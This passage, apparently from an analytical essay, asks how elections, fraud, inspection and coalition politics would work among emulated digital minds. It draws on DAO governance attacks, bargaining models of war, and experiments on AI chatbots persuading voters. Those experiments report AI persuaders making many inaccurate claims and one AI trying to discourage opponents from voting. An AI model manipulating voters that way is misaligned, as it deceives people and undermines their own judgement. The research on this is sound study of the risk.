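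Simpser's account and Little's can both be right if fraud is difficult for weak rulers. A ruler who makes thousands of officials falsify a count may not fool anyone about her popularity, but she shows that the officials obey her. Their obedience matters in a fight, so even a result that everybody knows is false could be good evidence of strength.

Higashijima's evidence suggests the opposite, that a landslide won by blatant fraud is more likely to be a sign of weakness. He argues that rigging makes a large victory more certain but destroys the credibility that makes the victory useful. In his account, rulers who can win support by distributing money can risk fairly honest elections, so they are less likely to use blatant fraud. He tests this on data from many autocracies and compares Kazakhstan, where Nursultan Nazarbaev relied less on blatant fraud as his position improved, with Kyrgyzstan,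 where protests after an election brought down the government in 2005. But successful fraud leaves few traces, so it is hard to be sure that strong rulers cheat less and are not just better at hiding it.

He also finds that a ruler can rig an election too little. In December 1991 Algeria held its first multiparty election, and the Islamic Salvation Front did so well that the army staged a coup, which led to a civil war. The votes were a good guide to what Algerians wanted, but not to what the army would accept. Preventing sham votes would therefore not be enough to keep the peace if most voters were on one side and the people with weapons were on the other.

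Ems would find it harder than humans do to discount each other's election results. Human fraud becomes more difficult as the numbers become absurd, so people can guess roughly how much to subtract. For a clan making copies, each extra voter costs about the same. If a vote is worth more than that, the clan should keep making copies until it runs out of hardware or credit. A rival that does not know how much the clan can borrow will not know how many votes to ignore. Little, Tucker and LaGatta note that reports of fraud are often central to protests after elections, and offer an explanation that treats an election as a public signal. A trusted report on how many copies each clan had made would give everyone the same figure to subtract.

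### Votes borrowed for a moment

Decentralised autonomous organisations that give one vote per token are the nearest real case to an electorate of copies that each run for an hour. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) explain in *SoK* that members gain no extra votes by opening more accounts, but do gain them by borrowing tokens.

On 17 April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion without collateral for the length of a single transaction. The attacker used the money to buy more than two-thirds of the votes in Beanstalk, an organisation that ran a digital currency meant to stay at one dollar. Under an emergency rule, the attacker then passed a proposal, presented as a donation to Ukraine, that handed over Beanstalk's funds. The attacker repaid the loan and disappeared, having made about $76 million. Beanstalk lost about $182 million. Morris (2022), in *Hackers stole $182 million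 in crypto*, reports that Beanstalk offered the attacker a $1.8 million bounty for returning 90 per cent of the money.

Someone with a majority of Beanstalk's votes would normally have had a great deal of money at stake in its future, but the attacker got a majority by borrowing for a moment. The vote was also dangerous because code carried it out at once. People carrying it out could have noticed that the majority no longer existed and refused. An em city that enforced its laws automatically would be vulnerable in the same way.

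Attackers can also gain votes without an instant loan. Feichtinger and colleagues list 28 attacks and similar incidents, half of which involved someone gaining control of enough tokens to sway a vote. In November 2023 an attacker spent ten hours buying tokens in the organisation Indexed Finance, proposed to take over its assets, voted for the proposal and sold the tokens. Other members narrowly defeated the proposal. Low turnout makes this kind of attack cheaper. Across the organisations that Feichtinger and colleagues studied, only about 5 per cent of all tokens were used to vote on average, so a stranger with slightly more than that could often outvote everyone who usually took part.

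After the theft, Beanstalk required a group of people to approve transactions, as Wango, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Security and Liquidity*, report. They also review other defences:

- A snapshot counts the tokens that each member held at some time before the vote, so that later purchases do not count.
- A holding period makes new owners wait before they can vote.
- Time-weighted voting gives more votes to members who have held their tokens for longer, or who promise to keep them.
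- A delay between a vote and its effects gives members time to stop a fraudulent proposal.

A snapshot of token holdings helped to save Indexed Finance when a second attacker arrived six days after the first with enough tokens to win. Members had already begun voting on a plan to lock the assets away forever, and he had bought his tokens too late for the snapshot to count them. He couldn't vote against the plan, which gave the weaker side something to bargain with. Neither side wanted to lose the assets, so he withdrew his own proposal in return for about $10,000.

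These defences also have drawbacks. Newcomers who arrive after a snapshot have no say, and time-weighting can leave long-standing members in control after their interests have changed. Time-weighting also gives little protection to a new organisation, where nobody has held tokens for long. The rules must also apply to administrators. In April 2025 an attacker gained control of one administrator's account at an organisation called UPCX and took about $70 million. UPCX had waiting periods for ordinary users but not for its administrators.

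### Checks and their cost in privacy

An em society could adapt some of these defences and add others:

| Check | Sham it could expose | What it reveals about honest ems | Who could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of copies | Copies made for election day | Every copy's source and date of creation | The registrar |
| Waiting period | Copies made for election day | Date of creation | Whoever sets its length |
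| Electricity meters | Overstated or concealed hardware | Total activity at each site | The power company |
| Hardware audit | Hidden copies, false speeds | Possibly every thought and memory on the machine | The auditor |
| Inspector mind | Any of the four | One answer, if it works as promised | Whoever chooses the question |

Hanson expects ems to want reliable records of their own copy histories, so much of the information for a public register would probably exist already. Putting it all in one place would show which clans had copies working on secret projects and which of a government's opponents had only one copy left. Some voting rules would need even more information. *Plurality* suggests giving less weight to the votes of people with close social ties, and acknowledges that this requires a system that records those ties.

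Waiting periods need only a date, although a city also has to decide how to count time for ems that run at different speeds. They test a faction's strength because it has to keep its voters in existence. Curve, a blockchain organisation that Wango and colleagues describe, goes further and gives more votes to members who lock up their tokens for longer, up to four years. A city could similarly give a vote to any copy whose clan paid in advance to run it for four years, which would cost about 35,000 times as much as running it for an hour. A clan that intended to keep its copies would lose little by paying early, but one that wanted them only for the election would pay for years of computing it did not need. The rule would also protect new copies from deletion, but it would exclude ems whose clans could not afford to pay in advance.

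Auditing only some places may move the fraud elsewhere. Researchers placed observers at randomly chosen polling stations during Ghana's 2012 presidential election, according to an abstract that Blattman quotes on his blog. The observers reduced overvoting, in which a station reports more votes than it has registered voters, but political parties shifted some of their fraud to other stations. Illegal copies of ems would be easier to move than ballot papers. Even a minute's warning would give a clan of kilo-ems plenty of time to hide them, so auditors would have to arrive unannounced at linked sites at the same time and run at least as fast as the ems they were inspecting.

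Electricity meters would be much less intrusive. Hanson expects ems to spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting hardware, so a site's electricity use would give a rough idea of how much computing it did. Metering could expose a clan that claimed 1,000 machines but had 100, or one that hid 900 machines. But the readings would not show whether the ems were soldiers or accountants, and they could be misleading if a clan had unusually efficient machines or its own power supply.

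An auditor would need to look inside a machine to find out who was running on it, and anyone who can read an em's file may be able to copy it. Hanson thinks most ems would fear having their minds stolen, because a thief could torture or enslave the copy, or learn its secrets. Frequent audits would therefore give many officials the chance to steal minds, one of the worst crimes in an em society.

### Inspectors that forget

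Bostrom and Shulman's digital inspector, which forgets what it has seen after reporting, could avoid this danger. They suggest that its code could be public so that anyone could check how it works. Hanson describes a similar use for short-lived copies he calls spurs, which could search private information for the police and report only violations.

An honest inspection would require more than public code. The machine's owner would have to be sure that the inspector was running the published code and had no other way to send information out, and the inspector would have to be sure that it was seeing the real machine. Hanson expects that ems could be put into simulations that they could not distinguish from reality, so a clan that controlled the inspector's surroundings could show it a simulated data centre with nothing illegal in it. The inspector would need its own trusted hardware and a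 physical connection that the clan could not alter. Even then, wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide, as Bostrom and Shulman warn.

Whoever chose the inspector's question would have great power. An inspector that can find unregistered copies can also find people who plan to vote against the government. Limiting each inspection to one yes-or-no answer protects privacy only if inspections are rare, because 20 such answers are enough to pick out one em from a million. A law would therefore have to limit how often inspectors came as well as what they could ask.

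The inspector's mistakes would be hard to correct. Suppose one machine in 1,000 hosts illegal voters, and the inspector finds all of them but also wrongly accuses 1 per cent of honest owners. In a city with 100,000 machines, the inspector would report 100 guilty owners and 999 innocent ones. It could not tell any of them what it had seen, because it would have forgotten. Sending in another copy of the same inspector would be a poor appeal, since it would probably make the same mistake. A sealed record of each inspection would help innocent owners clear their names, but whoever could break the seal would have access to the secrets that the inspector was supposed to forget.

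Rival factions might trust an inspector they had built together. Bostrom and Shulman consider this arrangement for "treaty bots", digital minds that enforce agreements, and point out that it fails if one side can hide a flaw that the other cannot detect. They suggest that the less skilled side could design the bot and the more skilled side check it, provided the less skilled side can build one that works. A weak faction in an em city might not be able to build one.

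A faction could also prove its strength voluntarily. Hanson describes a "safe" where two ems put copies of themselves to talk freely, and only a single yes or no comes out. In the safe, B could show its weapons to a copy of A's general. The copy would answer whether A should accept B's terms, and then end. A would learn that B was strong without learning where its weapons were. However, A's general would have to be willing to make a copy that lasted only for the meeting, and B would have to show an enemy all its defences and rely on the safe to keep them secret.

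## Manipulation of voters by more capable minds

One clan could decide a city's election by persuading others to vote its way, even if an inspector had confirmed that every voter was real, registered and long-lived. The result would misstate the clan's power only if the people it persuaded would do nothing more for it than vote.

### Whether persuasion counts as power

Suppose faction A has 600 supporters and faction B has 400, all equally strong, and a faction's chance of winning a war equals its share of the fighters. A clan in B persuades 200 of A's supporters to switch, and B wins the election by 600 to 400. B's real chance of winning a war depends on what the 200 converts would do if one started:

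| What the converts would do | B's real chance | B's chance according to the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Fight for B | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Stay at home | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Go back to A | 0.4 | 0.6 |

If the converts would fight for B, the vote accurately reflects B's strength, and leaving out persuaded voters would underestimate it. It is plausible that they would fight, because wars depend on persuasion too. A clan that can talk voters into changing sides might also talk soldiers into disobeying orders or workers into going on strike. The converts need not stay convinced for long if the clan can keep talking to them. Schneier (2023), in *December's Reimagining Democracy Workshop*, asks whether a country should write into its rules the extra influence that money already gives the wealthy. Someone who regards influence as power could answer that this is unnecessary because the ballots already reflect that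 influence.

But people who are persuaded to vote for a side may not be willing to fight for it, since voting takes a few minutes and fighting could kill them. The voters who are easiest to win over may be those who care least about the outcome, and they would make poor soldiers for either side. Persuasion also requires communication, which an enemy would try to cut off as soon as a war began. In the city of 1,000 ems, the guards could disconnect the clan's computers, and the voters it had persuaded would then hear only from the other side.

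A misleading vote doesn't always cause a war. Suppose the converts would go back to A, the prize is worth 100 and each side would lose 20 by fighting. If both factions believe the vote, they can settle on any share for B between 40 and 80. If they knew the truth, the range would be 20 to 60. Without causing a war, persuasion can therefore win B better terms than its strength would.

Trouble is more likely if A knows that the converts would come back and B does not. Each faction then puts its own chance of winning at 0.6 and demands at least 40, so a deal is still possible. If each would lose only 5 in a war, both would demand at least 55 and no deal would be possible.

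### What digital minds add

Bostrom and Shulman warn that exact copies would let campaigners try a speech on a voter, wipe her memory of it and try another, which human campaigners have never been able to do. They also warn that a manipulation perfected on one copy could then work on a whole clan.

A persuader who had a voter's file could repeatedly start a copy from the same saved moment, try a different argument each time, and keep any that changed the copy's vote. If each argument had a 1 per cent chance of working, 300 attempts would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that worked. At an hour each, the attempts would take as much computing as running one em at the same speed for twelve and a half days. Hanson thinks some ems would let anyone copy and run them, and the relatives of those ems would be the easiest voters to test arguments on.

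Rehearsing a conversation on copies of a voter would work less well if the voter had lived another year since being copied, or interrupted at a different point than the copies did. It would also wrong the copies. If they have the same moral status as the voter, the persuader would have deceived and then deleted 300 people.

A crude form of rehearsal already exists. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that an AI can draft many replies and pick the most persuasive, like a politician with a team of speechwriters. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this by training a second model on about 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind most. Using the reply it ranked highest out of at least 12 made open-source models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive, but leading commercial models gained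 about 0.6 points.

Giving the AI information about the person it was talking to added just 0.4 points. Other evidence on tailored messages is mixed. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people rated AI-written messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their political ideology. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. However, a persuader who knows a voter's age and party still has to guess how she will react, while one who has a copy of her could find out by rehearsing on the copy. The small gains from tailoring are therefore weak evidence about how well rehearsal would work.

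Fast minds would also have more time to prepare. A week between two debates gives a kilo-em about 19 subjective years. If a voter running at human speed takes ten seconds to reply, the kilo-em has almost three hours to plan its next sentence.

A maker of digital minds could choose what a voter wants instead of persuading her. Hanson assumes that engineers could make only limited changes to ems, so this applies mainly to other kinds of digital minds. Some minds might agree to have their motives changed. An employer could offer a promotion in return for greater loyalty, and a worker might not foresee that, once loyal, she would never want to change back. Bostrom and Shulman worry that pressure to adopt extreme loyalty could lead rival factions to commit ever more strongly to narrow causes.

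### What experiments show about machine persuasion

AI chatbots, though not ems, are the closest thing anyone has tested to a persuader much faster than its audience. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues, published in Nature, in which Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president in 2024. Polskie Radio reports that the AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. These shifts were about four times those from video advertisements in earlier elections. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift was over 10 points, possibly because people had less settled opinions on the issue.

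The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, later published in Science, was much larger. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one or more of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. The AI was most persuasive when instructed to provide facts and evidence. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by about 16 points, and by about 26 among people who initially disagreed. About 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

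*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled humans in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy before and after a text conversation, without being told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The AI shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did, 5.6 more than the best performers in a persuasion tournament, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

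The debaters then spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place. This did not make them detectably more persuasive. The AI normally sent 294 words in under a second, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

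This result suggests that speed alone could give an em with an ordinary human mind much of the AI's advantage. A kilo-em, running a thousand times faster than a human, could write 294 words in about half a second. But the reader still needs time to read them, so a kilo-em might gain little from running any faster, and a slow voter could protect herself by insisting on short messages.

### How long the effects last, and whether people act on them

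In all three studies, the researchers contacted some of the participants again:

| Study | Time since the conversation | How much of the AI's effect remained |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, as described by Vargiu and Nai | One month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | One month | 36 to 42 per cent |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 5 to 10 months | About 14 per cent |

In the 2026 study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A clan that won an election by this kind of persuasion might lose most of its converts within a year. If its rivals did not realise this, they would overestimate its support. But a clan that could talk to every voter again each month might keep most of its converts, though nobody has tested whether repeated conversations have lasting effects.

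The fourth experiment in the 2026 study tested whether people would act on what they had heard. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence, compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which AI's effects on people's attitudes and on their behaviour were uncorrelated. Joining a rebellion is a much greater sacrifice than giving away a few pence, so these results don't show that the converts in the earlier example would fight for B.

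Effects may be smaller in real elections. Aggarwal et al. (2023) say that survey experiments may overstate the effect of political advertising because participants pay unusual attention, may say what they think the researchers want to hear, and may change their minds back after the survey ends. The follow-ups measure whether the change lasts and make it less likely that participants were only trying to please the researchers, but they do not show that voters would choose to have these conversations. Conversations in the 2026 policy experiments typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants were paid for their time. In an election, voters can ignore a chatbot, and other campaigns can reply to it. If one voter in twenty had a conversation that moved them 4 points on a 100-point scale of support, the average shift across the electorate would be only 0.2 points. That could still decide a very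 close race, although a 0.2-point change in support does not necessarily mean a 0.2-point change in votes.

Persuaders might get attention more easily from ems than from humans. A persuader could copy itself to talk to every voter at once, and an employer who owned the hardware its workers ran on could make listening part of their job. But ems might also have defences that humans lack, such as archive copies of themselves that no campaign had reached.

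### Whether a manipulated vote is the voter's own

Even if manipulation never caused a war, it could still be wrong because the votes it produced would not express the voters' own judgement. By Kolodny's argument for equality, a clan that could reliably decide how its neighbours voted would be their superior, even if everyone had one vote. Manipulation would also violate Christiano's demand for visible equality, since people can check how many votes their neighbour has but not whether someone has rehearsed manipulating a copy of that neighbour.

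This objection cannot apply to all persuasion. Argyle, in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, observes that democracies depend on persuasion, and that ideally people change their minds after considering reliable evidence for a range of views. Manipulation instead exploits a weakness in someone's judgement. The experiments show how hard it can be to tell manipulation from honest persuasion. The AI mostly offered facts and arguments, as an honest persuader would. But in the 2026 study, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and people could barely tell which partners had made things up. A voter who hears 37 claims in 14 minutes may be responding to their number rather than their accuracy.

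The objection is stronger when the voters' motives are designed. A firm could make workers who were content with low pay and voted to keep it low. Bostrom and Shulman do not think it is generally wrong to design a mind's motives, but they warn that engineered consent is a poor safeguard. They think people should try not to make a mind that would probably be miserable, whether or not it approved of being made. By the same reasoning, the workers' votes are poor evidence that low pay is good for them, because the firm chose both the policy and their opinion of it.

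One reply is that if outside causes disqualified a vote, no vote would count, because everyone's values have outside causes. Nobody chooses their genes, parents or first school. A woman who votes for her parents' party did not choose her starting values any more than the designed worker did.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a free choice must have no outside causes, but the two voters may still differ in whether they can change their minds. Suppose each learns that the party she supports will close the only clinic or repair service she relies on. The woman may decide to vote for someone else. If the firm has fixed the worker's loyalty so that no evidence can weaken it, the worker will vote as the firm wishes whatever happens to her. Asking the worker whether she endorses her values would not reveal the problem, because the firm could design her to endorse them.

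Manipulation could also reach far more voters at once. Parents influence a few children, who also learn from teachers, from friends and from rivals of their parents' party. A maker, or a persuader with an argument that worked on a whole clan, could determine the opinions of a million minds at the same time.

The objection supports restrictions on makers and persuaders, but it doesn't justify taking the vote away from the designed worker. Many humans ignore evidence against their party and are still allowed to vote. A government that could disqualify manipulated voters would probably disqualify mostly its opponents. A maker might also give a mind strong initial values but leave it free to revise them, much as parents do.

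### Protecting the vote from bribes and threats

A ban on vote buying can protect voters from a bargain that leaves them all worse off. Suppose a measure would cost each of 1,000 voters 10 credits and earn a clan 5,000. The clan offers 501 voters 2 credits each to support it. Each accepts because her vote is unlikely to change the result. The measure passes, each seller is 8 credits worse off, and the clan makes almost 4,000.

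Secret ballots help enforce the ban and protect voters from threats, because people have little reason to buy or coerce a vote they cannot check. But Hanson expects that ems could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching parts of their brains into matching states, so a seller could prove how she had voted. Someone who had copied a voter that morning could also put the copy in a simulated polling station and watch how it voted. A secret ballot among ems would therefore require strict control over who could copy or read a mind.

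A vote buyer could pay opponents to stay at home even if the ballot were perfectly secret, since he could see whether they went out to vote. Persuasion can also be used to keep opponents from voting. According to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, the AI in the American experiment also tried to make its candidate's opponents less likely to vote. Secrecy doesn't protect against successful persuasion, because a convinced voter will do what the persuader wants even when nobody is watching.

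### Advisers for weaker voters

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that people might deal with highly persuasive AIs only through special interfaces or with the help of guardian AIs. Some simple advisers already exist. Villaplana and Malý (2026), in *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections*, describe free software that organises public information about candidates and is meant to leave the decision to the voter. *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* explores digital twins, AI models trained on a voter's preferences, which could assist the voter or act as an intermediary. A persuader could also practise its arguments on a digital twin, since the twin is a rough copy of the voter.

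An adviser might have to run as fast as a kilo-em persuader to keep up with it. If cost is proportional to speed, running that adviser would cost a million times as much as running the milli-em it advised. If a million milli-ems shared one adviser, each would pay about as much for it as for running itself, but anyone who corrupted the adviser could then mislead a million voters. Today's AI companies could gain similar power. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the suppliers of persuasive AI can decide which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign has equal access to them.

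Voters would be safer with several advisers built by rival clans. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that people who cannot check an AI themselves could each trust an authority who can, and see whether the different AIs agree. Agreement would be reassuring on a question of fact, such as whether a tax would close a clinic, but on a question of values it might only mean that the advisers' makers shared interests.

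A city could also limit how fast and at what length anyone may address a voter. This remedy has better experimental support than the others, because slowing the AI removed its advantage over coached debaters. The slowed AI would still have matched some of the world's best debaters in persuasiveness, so the limit would help well-prepared opponents more than ordinary neighbours.

### Limits on designing motives

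A law could forbid makers to build loyalty to a party, employer or candidate into ems, while letting them choose traits such as patience or curiosity. But a firm that wanted obedient voters could easily evade this law by interviewing 10,000 existing ems and copying the most compliant one. Bostrom and Shulman warn that market demand could turn copies of one unusually compliant mind into an enormous exploited underclass. To prevent this, the law would have to regulate which minds people could copy in large numbers, as well as how they made new ones.

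Another danger is that the state would design the minds. Bostrom and Shulman think we should prefer to create minds whose preferences do not conflict strongly with those of the existing population. That might make peaceful compromise easier, but it would give a government the same chance to favour its own side as copying licences would.

Another of their suggestions is to let an earlier saved state of a mind approve or veto later changes to it after seeing their effects. Hanson thinks ems could afford to save an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes, so a voter would have many earlier selves to consult. If an employer had altered her motives, a self from before the change could say whether it objected. This would be a poor check on ordinary persuasion, since an earlier self might also object to an honest change of mind. A persuader who had a copy of the earlier self could also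 work out how to win its approval.

### Random juries

The random juries that Hanson suggests could also make voters harder to manipulate. A city could secretly draw the jurors just before a decision, isolate them, and give each side equal time to address them at a speed they could follow. A persuader who did not know the names in advance would have to win over much of the population, and most of the persuasion's effect might fade before the draw. If the names leaked, however, a small jury would be much easier to manipulate than the whole electorate.

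A small jury also makes more mistakes by chance. If 55 per cent of the population would support a proposal after hearing the arguments, a majority of 101 randomly chosen jurors would reject it about 16 per cent of the time. With 1,001 jurors, this would happen less than once in 1,000 decisions. These figures hold only if the jurors are independent. If most of them came from one clan, an argument rehearsed on a single copy might win over the whole jury.

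Schneier (2025), in *Reimagining Democracy*, suggests that countries could assign voters to representatives at random, perhaps by birthday, instead of by where they live. Using birthdays would not work for ems if a copy's birthday were its creation date, because a clan could make all its copies on the same day and dominate that day's constituency.

A jury would be a poor way to show factions who would win a fight. Jurors have not chosen to take part, so their attendance is no evidence that they would make sacrifices for a cause. The guards might hear that a well-informed jury had voted against them and still have no reason to think anyone would resist if they ignored the vote.

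## Whether the weak stay safe when power shifts quickly

The guards can ignore a jury because they are already stronger than everyone else in the city. But a faction that is strong today can also be in danger if it expects a rival to overtake it soon, because the rival cannot bind itself to treat it well afterward. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, treats this commitment problem as one of two plausible reasons why rational states fight. The other is the private information that an election might reveal.

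### Why a declining faction may attack first

Suppose a slow faction and a fast faction share a prize worth 100 every year for ten years. The slow faction would win a war today with probability 0.7, but this will fall to 0.1 after the fast faction finishes building its new hardware next year. Whoever wins a war takes the whole prize from then on, but the war destroys a fifth of it. Both factions know all this.

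If the slow faction fights now, it expects 0.7 × 80 = 56 a year, or 560 over ten years. If it waits, it can get at most 100 in the first year. From then on, the fast faction could expect 0.9 × 80 = 72 a year from a war, so the slow faction can keep no more than 28 a year. Its total from waiting is at most 100 + 9 × 28 = 352, so it fights.

Both factions would prefer a deal that gave the slow faction 60 every year. The slow faction would get 600 instead of the 560 it expects from an immediate war, and the fast faction would get 400 instead of 240. The fast faction would gladly promise this, but a year later it could expect 72 a year from fighting, so it would no longer accept 40 a year.

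Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a condition for this kind of war. Let *d* be the fraction of the prize that war destroys and Δ the fall in the declining side's chance of winning. If both sides care almost as much about the future as the present, the declining side is sure to prefer war when:

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

If war destroys a fifth of the prize, a fall of more than 25 percentage points is enough. In the example, the fall is 60 points. If war destroyed half the prize, no fall would be enough.

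An honest vote doesn't help prevent war here, because neither faction is mistaken about the other's strength. A series of honest votes could even make war more likely, by showing the declining faction how quickly it is losing power. Fearon points out that such a faction may fight because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept, even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack it later.

The historical evidence is suggestive. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about 1914, arguing that fear of Russia's growing army made German leaders readier to risk war, but that they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way. Long civil wars are better evidence that mistaken beliefs are not the only cause of war. Powell cites figures showing that 39 of 123 civil wars that began between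 1945 and 1999 lasted at least ten years. Fighters usually know their opponents well long before then.

Powell shows that the same problem can arise when attacking first gives an advantage, because a faction that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first. With the same losses from war, no peaceful division is safe if a faction's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher when it attacks first than when it is attacked first. Fast ems could easily have such an advantage over slow ones, who might not notice a coup until it was over.

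It can also arise when the factions bargain over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands near Leningrad, partly because, as Fearon explains, the Finns thought Stalin would use them to demand more. The two countries then went to war. Among ems, giving up hardware or votes would be a similar concession, since a faction could use either to get more of both.

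A growing faction can sometimes prevent a war by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon notes that when European powers gained territory, they sometimes let their rivals make gains too. A growing clan could hand over half its new machines, if its rivals could be sure it had no others.

### A faction that doubles every month

Suppose a faction starts with a tenth of total strength and doubles every month, while its rival stands still:

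| Months | Growing faction's share of strength | Change in the past month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | |
| 1 | 18% | 8 points |
| 2 | 31% | 13 points |
| 3 | 47% | 16 points |
| 4 | 64% | 17 points |
| 5 | 78% | 14 points |
| 6 | 88% | 10 points |

A four-year term is long enough for 48 doublings, which would multiply the faction's strength by about 281 trillion. The faction would run out of hardware long before that, but it needs only four doublings to become the stronger side.

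If each faction's chance of winning a war equaled its share of strength, and war destroyed a fifth of the prize, the growing faction could gain from a revolt whenever its share of strength was more than 1.25 times its share of the prize. If the city divided the prize by votes and set the votes by strength, it would first have to update the votes after about 11 days. A kilo-em would live through 30 years in that time, and a milli-em through 16 minutes. A patient faction would not revolt so early, because it would have a much better chance later. But if officials waited until it was ready to fight, they would have to give it nearly all the votes at once.

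Frequent updates would also give the larger faction a strong reason to attack first. Suppose the prize is worth 100 a month for the 48 months of the term:

| What the larger faction does or accepts | What it gets over the term |
|---|---|
| Fights at once | About 3,460 on average |
| Accepts the best peace its rival would keep to | At most about 1,710 |
| Accepts votes that follow strength every month | About 380 |

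The second figure accounts for the growing faction's option to wait eight months and then fight for the rest of the term, which it would expect to yield about 3,090. The largest monthly change in strength is 17 points, below the 25 in Powell's condition. However, that condition compares only consecutive periods, and the larger faction can foresee several months of decline. By the fourth month, it would be so weak that the best peace would be slightly better for it than war. The danger of war is therefore greatest at the start, when the larger faction looks most secure.

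Updating votes could also reward an arms race. Suppose two equally rich factions divide 100 a year by votes, and each gets votes in proportion to what it spends on hardware and weapons that year. If one spends 25, the other does best to spend 25 too. Each then gets 50 but keeps only 25 after that spending. Suppose instead that they fought a war that destroyed a fifth of the prize, and the winner took the rest and no longer needed to arm. With even odds, each would expect 40 a year, so both would prefer war to the peace that the votes were supposed to protect.

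Powell describes a separate cause of war, which arises when deterring an attack forever costs more than trying to remove the threat. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A city could reduce the incentive to arm by updating votes less often, but the votes would then fall further behind the factions' real strength.

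### When the weaker members remove the strongest

Being strong can be dangerous if it makes others combine against you. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin find that members of a junta may try to reduce their own power to stay in the ruling coalition.

Acemoglu (2026), in *Introduction to Dynamic Voting and Constitutions*, sets out a simple version of the model. Any member of the ruling coalition can propose a smaller one. The proposal passes if the members of the smaller coalition who vote for it have more than half of the present coalition's strength. The smaller coalition then removes everyone else, and those removed have no further say. This continues until nobody who wants another removal can carry it out. Each member wants to survive and to have as large a share as possible of the final coalition's strength.

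Suppose four groups have strengths of 3, 4, 5 and 10:

| Coalition | Total strength | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Any two groups | 7 to 15 | The stronger has more than half and removes the weaker |
| 3, 4 and 10 | 17 | The group with 10 removes the others |
| 3, 5 and 10 | 18 | The group with 10 removes the others |
| 4, 5 and 10 | 19 | The group with 10 removes the others |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 12 | Stable |
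| All four | 22 | The groups with 3, 4 and 5 remove the group with 10 |

The strongest group has 10 of the total strength of 22, which is less than half, so it needs an ally. It could join with the group that has 5 to remove the other two, but it would then have two-thirds of the remaining strength and could remove its partner. It cannot credibly promise not to, so no group joins it. The other three have 12 between them and can trust each other more, because none of them is strong enough to rule the other two.

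Suppose three groups have power 3, 4 and 5. The two stronger groups could remove the weakest, but the group with 5 would then remove the group with 4. The group with 4 therefore protects the weakest group to protect itself, whether or not the groups like each other.

The strongest group would have done better if it had reduced its strength from 10 to 4.5 before the others acted. The groups with 3, 4 and 4.5 would then have formed the smallest stable coalition and removed the group with 5, and the formerly strongest group would have had 39 per cent of the final coalition's strength instead of nothing. But if it had grown from 10 to just over 12, it could have removed everyone else. In the model, a group can therefore gain from either disarming or racing to arm, depending on how close it is to ruling alone. At one doubling a month, growing from 10 to 12 would take about eight days. The others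 would have to act before then, and the strongest group would have good reason to hide its growth. Disarming would also reassure them less if it could rebuild by the end of the month.

Suppose the group with 3 is humanity, the group with 4 is the slow ems, and the other two are fast clans. Humans and slow ems survive by joining the weaker clan against the stronger one. But if the remaining clan's power then started doubling every month, it would be stronger than the humans and slow ems combined in about 15 days.

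Humans could survive with far less strength if they helped balance fast clans against each other. Suppose humans have a strength of 3 and three clans have 40, 41 and 42. The smallest stable coalition is the humans with the clans of 40 and 41. Neither clan can remove the other, because the humans could side with the one under attack. But if humans had only 0.5, they could not make up the difference between any two clans, so the three clans would remove them and share power. In this model, human safety depends more on whether humans can tip the balance between the strongest few clans than on how strong they are compared with ems in general. If the clans grow at different rates, humans could gain or lose that ability within days.

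Acemoglu warns that the model is not a good approximation to democracy, because voters who lose an election normally keep their say in the next one. The model is more like dealmaking in an autocracy, and was partly inspired by the series of eliminations in the Soviet Politburo. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that ruling coalitions are smaller in democracies, where the smallest coalition that can win takes power. With strengths of 3, 4 and 5, the two weaker groups could govern together and leave the strongest in opposition, because neither would need it in government for protection from the other. The safety of weak ems therefore depends largely on whether those who lose an election go into opposition or have their computers switched off.

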